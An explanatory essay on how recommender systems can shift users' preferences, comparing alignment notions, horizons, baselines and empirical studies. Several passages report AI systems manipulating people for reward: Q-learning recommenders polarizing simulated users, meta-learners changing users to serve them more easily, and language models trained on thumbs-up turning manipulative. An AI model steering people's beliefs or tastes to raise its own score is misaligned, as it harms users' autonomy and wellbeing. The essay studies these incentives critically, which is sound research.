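Ignoring later preferences altogether may seem safer. A system could learn what the person wants on the first day and score everything by that, so changing those preferences would not raise its score. Some AI training is similar in that developers first fit a model of what people want, then train a system to maximize that model's score.

People may change their minds for good reasons, but an objective that counts only their first-day preferences rewards the system for changing them back. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist on the first day. The system will show him conspiracy theories at every step, and if he drifts back to his earlier views, it will convert him again. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* calls this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences every few months might not help, because if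 the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will report wanting to remain one.

This objective, like the rule that lets the earlier self decide, would have kept the pop listener from getting into jazz. The language learner's feed, with its endless sitcoms, already looks a little like what this objective would produce.

Fixed scores don't even guarantee that the system won't change the user's preferences. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that scores by his initial preferences encourages him to write, and this changes his preferences. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and rates every further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

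### Eight notions of alignment

The paper compares eight answers to the question of whose preferences a system should serve. Its names for them are in the first column.

| Notion | How it scores a step | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at that step | Rewards converting Bob |
| Final reward | By her preferences at the end | Rewards converting Bob even with a horizon of one step |
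| Initial reward | By her preferences at the start | Locks people in, and still turns Derek into an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences she would have had without the system | Cannot credit improvements on that course, and still pushes Derek |
| Constrained real-time reward | By her preferences at that step, with a ban on altering their natural course | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
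| Myopic reward | By her current preferences, for the next step only | Still permits clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer judges correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and serving it can still change people |
| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences she could come to have | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

The last of these, UD ("unambiguous desirability"), is the paper's own proposal and the most cautious about harm. A policy passes if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as having no system. From the policies that pass, the designer picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The versions of Taylor disagree about which career is better, but all agree that staying undecided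 is worst, so the system may encourage either career.

People's earlier and later selves seldom agree that much about taste. Under ParetoUD, the pop listener's earlier self could veto a year of jazz if she rated it below her usual queue, as she probably would. For Bob, the rule permits only inaction, which seems right.

A second example shows why all eight notions have problems. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which she doesn't want, or do nothing. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more of them, even when she is tired. Diana's case has the same structure as Bob's: the earlier self objects to the change and the later self approves of it. Many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. A rule based only on the structure and the scores can't do both, because the two cases are identical in those respects.

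To treat the two cases differently, a designer has to add a judgment that the numbers don't include, such as which self is thinking more clearly or whether the change came about fairly. The designer can use the seven questions to make that judgment. The 2024 paper acknowledges that its model represents second-order preferences poorly, because a person in the model can evaluate what the system does but cannot directly evaluate a change from one set of preferences to another. The language learner's wish to enjoy harder films is a second-order preference.

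These proofs show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would fail in a real feed. The paper chooses scores that a person might plausibly report, and its labels of good and bad outcomes are judgements that it invites readers to dispute. It also assumes that the designer knows every preference the person could come to have, which strengthens the negative result because Bob's two selves would disagree even with perfect information. The paper is still fairly hopeful about practice, because people manage to help friends whose wants are changing without a theory of how to do it.

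### Choosing the horizon

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether shortening a system's horizon would remove the incentive to change users. Some recommended keeping systems myopic, while others gave examples of influence that appears even at a horizon of one step. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* reconciles these views by separating the ways the horizon matters. A system cannot learn a strategy that takes longer than its horizon to carry out. A short horizon also leaves less time for later gains to make up for the reward lost in changing someone, as with Bob. But it leaves any later harm out of the objective.

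Clickbait is the standard example of damage that a myopic objective misses. A misleading headline wins a click now but makes the reader trust the next recommendation less. Because the objective doesn't include that lost trust, the system keeps choosing the headline. According to the paper, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and its tests were successful. But a horizon long enough to include the lost trust may also be long enough for the system to learn that habit-forming material increases its reward.

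The effect can reverse more than once. In one of the paper's worked examples, influence yields a reward of -10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while inaction yields 1 per step. Influence is the better choice only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. Lengthening the horizon from 5 to 10 would create the incentive, and lengthening it further to 20 would remove it. A designer therefore can't call a horizon safe without some idea of how soon the influence they fear would increase reward and how long the increase would last.

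Identifying a real system's horizon also takes some care. X's published formula adds up predicted actions on a single post, and taken alone it doesn't count what the reader will like next month. But a system that picks items greedily can still have a long horizon. The paper's example is YouTube in 2016, which chose each video for its predicted effect on watch time over the whole session. Each retraining on fresh logs both measures how much session time the current way of choosing produces and shifts the choices towards whatever produced more. Reinforcement learning improves its policies by the same two steps.

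### How a myopic feed narrows people anyway

Suppose a feed is truly myopic and the documentary viewer has a 0.50 chance of tapping a clip and a 0.45 chance of tapping a documentary. The app shows clips in every slot. Suppose also that each week of clips lowers his chance of tapping a documentary by 0.01 and doesn't change his chance of tapping a clip. After 20 weeks, his chance of tapping a documentary is 0.25.

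His taste narrowed even though the app gained nothing from the change. The app would have made the same choices, showing clips at 0.50, if his taste had stayed fixed. If he came back from a holiday with his interest in long films at 0.60, the app would have no recent documentary taps to learn this from.

Two studies model versions of this loop. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated recommenders that learn from behaviour their recommendations already affected, and found that users' behaviour became more alike without bringing them more value. Kalimeris and colleagues (2021) modelled users whose preferences drift towards whatever the system recommends while the system adapts to those preferences, and worked out when these two changes amplify an initial leaning. The first study shows narrowing in what people consume, while the second assumes that preferences change, so it can show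 the effects of drift but not how much real viewers drift.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the wider phenomenon auto-induced distributional shift, in which an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. A recommender does this when it changes its users' tastes or drives some users away. Krueger and colleagues worried that an algorithm might start to benefit from such shifts without its designers noticing. As the 2024 paper reports their argument, myopia can keep a system from learning that influence is rewarded, but some feature of the training setup can accidentally let it learn this.

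In their experiments that feature was meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how the system learns according to how well it performs over time. The inner learner optimises only for the next response, but the outer process favours learners whose users have become easier to serve. In a toy content-recommendation environment, strong meta-learners improved their performance by changing the users. An engineer who checked only the inner objective would have concluded that the system was myopic and missed its incentive to change users.

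### What evidence each claim needs

Russell's passage combines three claims: that the objective rewards changing people, that a system trained on it learns to do so, and that the feeds people use are doing so now. Freitas-Groff accepts something close to the first and asks for evidence of the last, so much of their apparent disagreement is about how far one can infer the last from the first.

There is a strong mathematical case that an objective can reward changing the user. This requires that the user's preferences can change, that the score rises when they do, and that the horizon is long enough for later gains to make up for any score lost early on. Published work shows that some companies train for more than the next click. Besides YouTube's work on longer horizons, Cai and colleagues (2023) described using reinforcement learning to raise user retention on a short-video service with a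 very large audience.

A commenter replying to zdgroff pointed to a paper on Facebook's experiments with reinforcement learning for notifications. Facebook used a method that estimates future reward rather than a simpler one based only on the immediate response. The commenter took this as a sign of at least some short-term planning and became more worried about recommenders. But the paper didn't analyse the experiments closely enough to tell whether the simpler method would have done as well. The incentive to change users would also depend on whether the information Facebook gave the system reflected their preferences at all. Retention figures are also weak evidence about taste, since people may come back more often because the videos suit them better.

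Whether a trained system exploits the incentive has to be tested by experiment, and most experiments on recommenders use simulated people. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) coined the term user tampering for a recommender that shifts its users' opinions in order to raise later engagement. They trained Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to recommend political content to simulated users. It consistently learned to polarize them with its early recommendations and then serve content that matched the resulting views. Carroll and colleagues had the same concern in their 2022 simulation, which penalized such shifts. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes manipulative behaviour in language models trained to get a thumbs-up from users.

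The simulations resolve part of Freitas-Groff's doubt by showing that an ordinary algorithm can find a strategy for steering people if one exists. They can't show how large the effect is in real people, because whoever writes a simulation decides how far a recommendation moves a simulated user. Freitas-Groff argued that real people may move so little that noise hides the benefit to the system. He added in the discussion that lasting influence would probably take many recommendations, and that the immediate clicks on all those videos would count far more toward the system's objective than any later change in the viewer. The Bob example assumes that he converts after one exposure, and the calculation would be quite different if he needed five hundred.

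There is little public evidence about feeds in actual use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* treats it as an open question whether recommenders trained by reinforcement learning find harmful ways to influence users over the long term. Poor predictions, a changing audience, filtering and re-ranking may weaken whatever a system learns. Widespread extreme content in a feed would not prove that the system had learned such influence, because a system maximizing only immediate clicks would show it too. Evidence that users became more extreme would not prove it either, since that could be a side effect.

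The forum discussion produced two designs for a better test. Zdgroff suggested giving one group of people a recommender and another group none, then placing both in the same environment to see whether the first group had become easier to predict. A commenter replied that this would reveal an effect on people without explaining why the algorithm chose what it did, and suggested instead offering the algorithm a choice between an item that is likely to be clicked and one that is less likely to be clicked but polarizes those who click it. If the system kept choosing the polarizing item, it would be getting fewer clicks now, and researchers could look for a compensating gain in the later behaviour of the people it polarized. The commenter wasn't sure that suitable items exist, and zdgroff thought that even the simpler experiment would mean little without access to a major platform's algorithm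 and data on the scale it uses.

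## Choosing a comparison: what would the user have come to like otherwise?

Zdgroff's experiment would have compared people who used a recommender with people who didn't. Every claim that a system shifted someone's taste depends on a comparison like this, even if nobody states it. By the end of the year the documentary viewer watched only clips, but he might have given up long films anyway, perhaps because he had a baby and lost his free evenings. The app's effect is the difference between his taste now and the baseline, which is the taste he would have developed without the recommender or with a different one. Nobody can observe the baseline directly, because he did use this app that year.

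People who accuse platforms of "amplifying" certain posts face the same problem. In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) point out that the accusation implies a comparison with another algorithm that would have shown the post to fewer people, and that critics don't always say which one. They think no baseline is neutral, since nobody can say how many people ought to see a particular item. They advise naming the baseline and preferably comparing several algorithms.

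The choice of comparison can make a large difference to the estimate of the app's effect. Suppose the documentary viewer's liking for clips was 0.2 when he installed the app and is now 0.9, on a scale where 1 is the most he could like anything. A chronological feed of the channels he follows would have brought it to 0.3, and a random selection from the app's catalogue, which is mostly clips, to 0.5. The app therefore raised his liking for clips by 0.7 compared with when he installed it, by 0.6 compared with the chronological feed, and by 0.4 compared with the random selection.

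### Possible baselines

A user's initial preferences are the simplest baseline, because using them requires no guess about what would have happened. But this baseline attributes every change to the system, including changes it didn't cause. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) demonstrate the problem in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* with a simulated agent that loses points for any departure from the starting state. The agent has to cross a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt is carrying a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. A music service with the same kind of penalty would have a reason to stop the pop listener from picking up jazz from a friend.

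Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the system had done nothing avoids this problem but creates another. In a second environment, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that will break if it stays on a moving belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline, and the agent keeps losing points for it. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a recommender could collect plays by interesting someone in jazz and then steer her back to pop to reduce its penalty.

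Krakovna and colleagues remove this incentive by comparing each step with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. An effect that takes a month to appear would then become part of the baseline before it was counted, so they also project what would follow from taking the action and from skipping it. Even so, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) warns that doing nothing is not always safe. Doing nothing is also hard to define for a feed, since the homepage has to show something.

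Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations as their comparison. Ideally, they would compare the user with an "omniscient" version of herself who could see and take in all the available content, and whose taste was not shaped by a small, biased selection. Nobody can collect data from such a person, but a random feed at least has no strategy behind it, so they call the changes that occur under it "natural preference shifts".

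A random baseline may still include some of the recommender's influence that it is supposed to leave out. Stray and colleagues note that people who make content adapt it to whatever the algorithm favours. If four-fifths of an app's videos are clips, a random feed will be about four-fifths clips too, and the catalogue may be full of clips because the recommender spent years promoting them.

One advantage of a chronological feed is that platforms can test it on real users. According to Tech Policy Press' *What will amplification mean in court*, it makes most sense where users follow accounts, because those accounts provide a clear set of posts to put in order. It would be less useful on a music service where listeners don't follow anyone.

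Chronological feeds also have effects. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes behavior* reports an experiment that moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. This experiment, like one that switched X's algorithm on and off, measures the difference between two feeds that both influence people.

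Such experiments also take time, and their control groups are never fully separate from other users. Stray and colleagues report that users in some experiments took three to six months to adapt. Twitter kept 1 percent of its users on a chronological feed permanently, but those users still interacted with everybody else, including people whose behaviour the ranking algorithm had changed.

The remaining candidate is the user's own plan for her tastes. Ashton and Franklin use the term "conative preferences" for what people want their future preferences to be. They mention an introverted professor who acts like an extravert because he wants to be a good teacher. An investigator could ask a user how she hoped her tastes would change and compare that with how they did change.

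For the language learner, the most useful baseline is what she planned to come to like. Her taste hasn't changed, so comparing it with her initial preferences shows no effect, while comparing it with her plan shows that something went wrong. But many people plan to enjoy difficult films and never do, whatever their feeds recommend, so the recommender isn't responsible for the whole gap between her plan and her present taste. To find out how much it is responsible for, she still needs to forecast how her taste would have developed with another feed.

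### Estimating the shift from logs

Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method is meant to produce such forecasts before a company deploys a new recommender. The simulations by Chaney, Kalimeris and others used rules that researchers wrote for how users behave. Carroll and colleagues instead train a model on logs to learn how preferences change.

The logs record each list of items a user saw, called a slate, and the item she chose, but not how much she liked it. The researchers therefore have to assume a rule connecting liking to choice, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Under this rule, a user is more likely to choose an item the more she likes it and the larger its share of the slate. Another number sets how consistently she chooses. At zero, she picks at random from the slate, and at a high value she nearly always picks a favourite.

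They then train a neural network on the histories. The network estimates a user's next preferences from what she has seen and chosen so far, and the choice rule uses that estimate to predict what she will pick from the next slate. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the choices in the logs. In the process, the network learns how preferences tend to change after different slates, although the logs don't record the preferences themselves.

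To test a new recommender, the researchers let it offer a slate to a simulated user. The network predicts her choice, the software adds the slate and choice to her history, and the cycle repeats. The researchers average many runs to forecast her preferences under the new system. For the baseline, they run the same simulation with random slates.

Existing users are harder to handle because the old recommender may already have changed their preferences. For these users, the method estimates their initial preferences from their later choices, then simulates the baseline from there. These estimates were somewhat less accurate than the others in the paper's tests.

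The last step is to measure the shift:

D = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ(π) − xₜ · uₜ(safe)], summed over the steps t

Here π is the recommender's policy, its rule for choosing slates, and xₜ is the item the user picks at step t under that policy. Her preferences at that step are uₜ(π) after using the recommender, and uₜ(safe) is what they would have been under the baseline. Items and preferences are both lists of numbers. The dot multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results to give how much she values the item. E is the average over her possible histories.

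The item is the same in both terms, so D measures how much more she enjoys what she chose than she would have with her baseline tastes. Unlike an ordinary distance, D can be negative, and it doesn't reflect changes in her liking for things she didn't choose. Suppose a year of clips destroys the documentary viewer's interest in long films without changing how much he likes clips. If the app showed him only clips, D would be zero.

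### What happened in the simulation

Testing the method requires knowing people's true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues simulated users. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and she values an item more the closer its direction is to hers. Tastes start at around 130 degrees and drift towards those that users expect their feed to satisfy, as in an economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues (2021). Users also choose more consistently when their tastes are near 80 or 270 degrees, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them.

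The logs contained 10,000 trajectories, each ten steps long. The researchers trained the network on 7,500 of them and used the rest to check its predictions. They then compared myopic and long-horizon recommenders, each in an ordinary and a penalized version. The ordinary versions maximized only engagement. The penalized versions maximized an equally weighted sum of engagement, the value of the chosen items under the user's initial preferences, and their value under the preferences she would have developed with a random feed.

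The table gives totals per trajectory, averaged over 1,000 trajectories. For these results, the researchers trained and scored the recommenders with full access to how the simulated users worked.

| Recommender | Engagement | Same items, initial preferences | Same items, random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
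| Penalized myopic | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Penalized long-horizon | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon system got the most engagement by driving users' tastes into one small region of the circle. Under random slates, their tastes stayed more spread out and drifted towards the other region. With those tastes, users would on balance have disliked the items they chose under the long-horizon system, which is why its score is negative. The myopic system pushed tastes in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but less far.

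With the random feed as the baseline, D is the engagement column minus the random-feed column. This gives 8.58 for the long-horizon system, 3.70 for the myopic one and 0.71 for the penalized long-horizon one. With initial preferences as the baseline, D for the penalized long-horizon system is −0.93, because users would have enjoyed its items more on the first day than when they chose them.

Carroll and colleagues treat the sum as a better proxy for value than engagement alone. The penalized long-horizon system was trained to maximize that sum, so its score of 16.05 is less impressive than it looks. The score shows that the training worked, but the claim that users were better off depends on accepting the two baselines. They call the loss of engagement from the penalty slight, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 percent, which few companies would consider minor.

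The researchers built the environment so that a long-horizon system would have an incentive to shift preferences and would act on it. They acknowledge that not every real setting has this property. The experiment therefore shows that the method can detect and reduce a shift when there is one, but it doesn't measure how much any actual platform changes its users.

A company would also have to rely on the learned network, since it has no access to users' true preferences. When the researchers used the network to score the ordinary long-horizon system, its sum came out at 8.91 instead of 6.33, and its random-feed score at 2.05 instead of −1.09. The network still ranked the systems correctly, but its scores did not show that users with baseline tastes would have disliked the items. With real people the error would be hard to catch, because a company can check predicted choices against the logs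 but not predicted preferences, and different preferences can lead to the same choices.

### When the larger shift is the welcome one

Even a perfect estimate would leave a problem. It appears at one late step for the documentary viewer and the pop listener, with the random feed as the baseline for both.

| User | Item chosen | Value now | Value under the baseline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary viewer | Short clip | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
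| Pop listener | Jazz record | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The measure flags the pop listener's discovery more strongly than the documentary viewer's drift into clips. Discovery often leads people to love things they would otherwise have ignored, which makes the gap large. The gap may be small for someone who drifts into watching more of what was already everywhere.

The gap is still useful for deciding where to look. A company with millions of users can't interview all of them, but it could pick those with large gaps and ask whether they are glad of the change and how it came about. Carroll and colleagues similarly say that a policy far from the baseline warrants investigation. They also accept that no list of safe shifts will be complete, so the measure will sometimes penalize harmless systems. But once the penalty is part of training, the system learns to recommend less jazz without anyone investigating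 the change or asking the listener about it.

Ashton and Franklin think penalizing the wrong kind of shift is promising, but they criticize Carroll and colleagues for using a random slate to represent natural development. Their larger complaint is that the method doesn't account for users' second-order preferences. A better baseline would address only the complaint about random slates. If the pop listener's gap were 0.55 under a more realistic baseline, the estimate of the service's influence would be more accurate, but she would be just as glad to have found jazz.

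The language learner's case shows the opposite error. If she values sitcoms at 0.7 now and would have valued them at 0.7 under the baseline, her gap is zero and nobody investigates. Using her own plan as the baseline may not help, because the formula scores only what she chose. If things had gone as she hoped, she might have liked sitcoms just as much and French films much more. To detect that loss, an investigator would also have to score the films she wanted to learn to enjoy.

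### Limiting what a system may do

A baseline can also be built into the system's objective, so that the system gains nothing by changing users' preferences. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe preferences as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify which ones a system should bring about and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing them. Their method scores each action as if the user's preferences had developed as they would have after some default action.

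In the example of the music service with ten slots, the unfamiliar style scored higher than pop because the listener came to like it. If the default is to play pop, the method scores the unfamiliar style as if she had never come to like it, so pop scores higher and the service has no reason to cultivate a new taste in her.

A myopic feed has no incentive to change the documentary viewer's taste, but it could still do so by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add the condition that preferences must be stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable. The viewer's taste may not be, since even a myopic feed could wear it down. Their method also depends on a model of the user, because no experiment can measure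 the quantity it needs beyond a single step.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting the shift directly, whether or not the system has an incentive to cause it. One of their examples is a recommender that shows more and more short, stimulating content until people engage less with longer material. Their measure of influence is:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ] under π, E[θₜ] under π₀)

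Here θₜ is the person's preferences at step t, π is the system's policy, π₀ is the baseline policy, and d is some measure of the distance between the two expected states. The sum of Δ(t) over all steps must stay within a budget B, meant to limit the size of the change, and Δ(t) must never exceed a cap δ, meant to limit its speed.

The baseline policy varies with the setting: it might be minimal intervention in some, but for an educational system Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor. A tutor baseline would suit the language learner if she used an app to study French, because a tutor would have tried to change what she could enjoy. Kanwal and Tran also concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person is already on a harmful course, as in addiction. A feed that helped somebody lose interest in gambling videos would have to depart from that baseline.

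The formulas don't quite match the proposal's aims. The cap limits how far the person may be from the baseline at any moment, so a system could jump to the cap in one step. Limiting speed would require a cap on how much Δ changes between steps. The budget counts a lasting change again at every step. With a budget of 10, a constant gap of 0.4 uses it up in 25 steps, even if nothing has changed since the first step. Because Δ compares averages, a system that might push someone strongly in either of two opposite directions could appear to have almost no influence.

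Some of this can be fixed, and Kanwal and Tran present the scheme as a sketch, leaving the distance, the limits and the baseline for later work. A harder problem is that the limits don't depend on whether a change is good. If the distance is the gap in liking, a cap of 0.5 would allow the documentary viewer's shift of 0.4 and forbid the pop listener's shift of 0.65. The proposal includes other constraints for this reason, including that the person should still endorse what happened when looking back at the end.

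A true speed limit would at least give people more time to notice that they are changing and to object. The pop listener had from spring to autumn to decide whether she liked how the jazz was changing her taste. But the documentary viewer's taste also changed slowly, over a year, and he may never have noticed.

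## Telling a new taste from new information and biased ratings

The pop listener had months to notice her taste changing, but an investigator with only her log could misread the change. Suppose the log shows that she played two jazz albums in January and thirty in October, and that her jazz ratings rose from three stars to four and a half. At least four different things could explain these changes.

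She may have just discovered the albums, and would have liked them as much a year earlier. She may have learned to appreciate them, and now hear things in a bass line that she used to miss. The service may have shown a predicted rating of 4.6 stars beside each album, and her own ratings may have drifted towards it. Or her taste may have changed, so that she wants something different from music than she did in January.

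Learning to appreciate jazz and coming to want something different are changes of taste, but finding out that an album exists and giving a rating that follows the rating shown on the screen are not.

### Finding out about a film

MovieLens is a free, noncommercial website that predicts how its users would rate films and suggests what to watch, but doesn't show the films. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) report a six-month experiment on the site to learn why people watch what a recommender suggests. A suggestion can make someone aware of a film, which the researchers call exposure. It can also indicate that the person would probably enjoy the film, which they call information.

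For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and went down the list three at a time, randomly assigning one film from each trio to each of three groups. Films in the recommendation group could appear among the eight "top picks" on the user's homepage. Films in the exposure group appeared only in a survey, where the user saw the title and poster, but not the site's prediction, and guessed how she would rate the film. Control films appeared in neither place. The films in a trio had nearly the same predicted rating, so a difference in how often people watched them had to come from how the site presented them.

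The main analysis covered 1,006 users.

| Group of films | Share watched | Share whose details page the user opened |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Exposure only | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Recommended | 3.0% | 5.7% |

Showing someone a poster added 0.2 percentage points to the chance that she watched the film, and recommending it added 1.8. The first figure probably understates the effect of exposure a little, because a place in the top row of a homepage attracts more attention than a poster in a survey.

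The surveys give a second reason to think that information matters. Users were more likely to watch a film if they expected to like it and felt sure of their guess. When they had been unsure about a film, a recommendation made them surer and moved their guess towards the site's prediction. In a later account of the experiment, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues (2024) add that information had the stronger influence of the two, particularly on less experienced users.

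None of this requires anyone's taste to change. In the theory behind the experiment, each user has a fixed liking for every film but doesn't know what it is until she watches. Watching one film also helps her predict how much she'll like similar ones, and the researchers found some evidence of this in users' answers. Someone who tries a Korean thriller, loves it and watches ten more in a month may have discovered a taste she already had, even though her log would show a new genre taking over.

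The same theory offers an innocent explanation for the documentary viewer. People in the experiment avoided films they were unsure about, and a two-hour documentary is a riskier choice than a clip whose appeal is obvious in three seconds. If uncertainty about documentaries is putting him off, he would watch them again with better descriptions of each one.

### Learning to appreciate it

Economists have a well-known account of acquired taste, which George Stigler and Gary Becker set out in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They proposed to explain behaviour without ever assuming that tastes change. On their account, people don't ultimately want records or hours of listening. They want music appreciation, which each person produces from time and skill:

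M = f(t, S)

Here M is appreciation, t is the time spent listening and S is the listener's accumulated skill, which Stigler and Becker treat as a kind of capital. Past listening and education add to S, and a more skilled listener gets more appreciation from an hour of music. Someone who hears a lot of good music therefore listens more over time because she has become better at appreciating it, even though her taste hasn't changed.

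Using the simplest version of the formula, M = t × S, suppose an hour of sitcoms gives the language learner 1.0 unit of enjoyment and an hour of difficult French film gives her 0.3. After sixty hours of practice, an hour of French film would give her 1.2. If her skill arrived all at once at the end, she would give up 60 × 0.7 = 42 units while practicing and need another 210 hours, at a gain of 0.2 per hour, to make up for them. A feed that maximizes tonight's enjoyment will never suggest the first hour of practice. She may not choose it either when she is tired, even if she would later be glad she had practiced.

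Stigler and Becker treat harmful addiction as the reverse case, in which using something today lowers the pleasure the same amount will bring later. They can therefore describe both good and bad habits without referring to a change in taste.

This flexibility is also the account's weakness, because unless someone measures skill separately, an economist can redescribe almost any change in liking as a change in S. Callard's music student would probably object too, since she thinks she is coming to value something new, not just getting better at producing what she always wanted. The account becomes testable when there is evidence of the skill besides the liking. For example, the pop listener can say what she listens for in a bass line, and a teacher could check whether the language learner follows fast dialogue without subtitles. Play counts and star ratings don't provide either kind of evidence.

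### Ratings that follow the displayed score

Star ratings seem to be a better guide to taste than clicks, because people usually give them after trying the item. In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) point out that many one-star reviews come from confirmed buyers, so even a purchase is weak evidence that someone will like the item. But a rating can be used to check a prediction only if the prediction didn't influence it.

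*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius et al., 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on how the rating a system displays affects people's own ratings. In two of them, people watched television programmes under different conditions and rated them immediately afterwards. The third examined the effect within individual participants. The displayed rating acted as an anchor, pulling people's own ratings towards it. How strongly it pulled depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they were not merely echoing the number. The effect was also linear, meaning that a displayed score twice as far off moved ratings about twice as much.

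Suppose every star of error in the displayed score moves the viewer's rating by 0.3 stars. She would have given a programme 3.0, but the system shows her a prediction of 5.0, so she gives it 3.6. The prediction was wrong by 2.0 stars but now appears to be wrong by only 1.4. The system then trains on the 3.6 as though it were her independent opinion. Adomavicius and colleagues call this preference pollution.

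The score may have changed how much she enjoyed the programme, in which case 3.6 is an honest report. This is consistent with the 2013 paper, which describes preferences as something people construct when asked, partly from the displayed score. But according to *The Value of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2021), an earlier experiment by Cosley and colleagues (2003) found that a displayed prediction could raise or lower people's ratings of films they had already seen. The prediction came too late to affect how they experienced the film, so at least some of the effect must be on the rating alone. The television viewers answered straight after watching, so their ratings cannot show that any change in enjoyment lasted.

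Anchoring also complicates the MovieLens result. After a recommendation, users' guesses moved towards the site's prediction, which could happen whether the site had informed or anchored them. The researchers anticipated this in their 2021 plan and argued that the shift was more likely to reflect information if users also became more certain. This test helps, but an official-looking prediction could make people feel surer without teaching them anything. It is more reassuring that users' guesses matched their later ratings on average, and that the guesses they felt unsure about were further off.

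How much people can learn from a displayed score depends on the product. Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2025) ran a large online experiment in which some markets sold products that everybody ranked the same way and others sold products on which tastes differed. Ratings helped people choose when they agreed about quality. When tastes differed, ratings didn't help, but filtered ratings and algorithmic recommendations did. A shopper who defers to the average score for a phone charger is probably being sensible, but a listener who does the same for a jazz album learns mostly about other people's tastes.

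### Buying more and buying alike

Changes in the kinds of things people like are harder to study, and most researchers have approached them through what people consume. Fleder, Hosanagar and Buja (2009), in *Recommender Systems and their Effects on Consumers*, asked whether a music recommender makes its users more alike. They studied a free add-on to Apple's iTunes that suggested artists similar to the one playing. When someone installed it, the add-on read the full history of her music library, so the researchers could see what she had collected before receiving any recommendations.

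They compared 1,794 people who installed the add-on in March 2007 with 858 who installed it in May or later. From January–February to March–April, the number of songs the March group added to their libraries rose by 51 percent, while the other group's fell by 8 percent.

The researchers then linked any two users who had added at least one artist in common. In the March group, the share of pairs that were linked doubled from 23 to 46 percent, while in the comparison group it stayed at 19 percent. But two people who each add more songs are more likely to share an artist by chance. When the researchers drew random samples to hold the number of songs constant, the March group's share rose only from 23 to 27 percent, so most of the increase came from people adding more songs.

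Fleder and colleagues call the remaining four points a "taste effect", meaning that users chose a more similar mix of artists. The name is too strong, because new information can produce this effect without any change in taste. For example, the add-on may introduce a user to an artist they had never heard of but would have loved at any time in the past ten years.

The size of the change is also open to doubt. People chose when to install the add-on, and some may have done so because they were already becoming more interested in music. About half of the March group uninstalled it before the study ended and dropped out of the data. Fleder and colleagues accept that this may exaggerate the effect, but they think its direction is right.

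### Narrower listeners and more varied audiences

Two studies of Spotify seem to contradict this one, partly because "diversity" has two meanings. Individual diversity is how varied one person's listening is, and total diversity is how much variety there is across everybody. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with four users who each play a different show. If a recommender persuades all four to play the same two shows, each person's listening becomes more varied, but the group plays two shows instead of four.

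For individual diversity they use Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ s × ln(s)

where s is the share of a person's plays that falls in each category. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, someone who plays nine comedy episodes for every one of true crime scores 0.33, and someone who divides her time equally between them scores 0.69.

The experiment ran for two weeks in the spring of 2019 and covered 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on Spotify. All saw a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the app's homepage. For about half, a model chose the podcasts based on their music history. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country.

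| Outcome | Effect of personalizing the shelf |
|---|---|
| Users who played at least one podcast | +36% |
| Podcast plays per user | +29% |
| Individual diversity, among those who played any | −12% |
| Differences between users | +6% |

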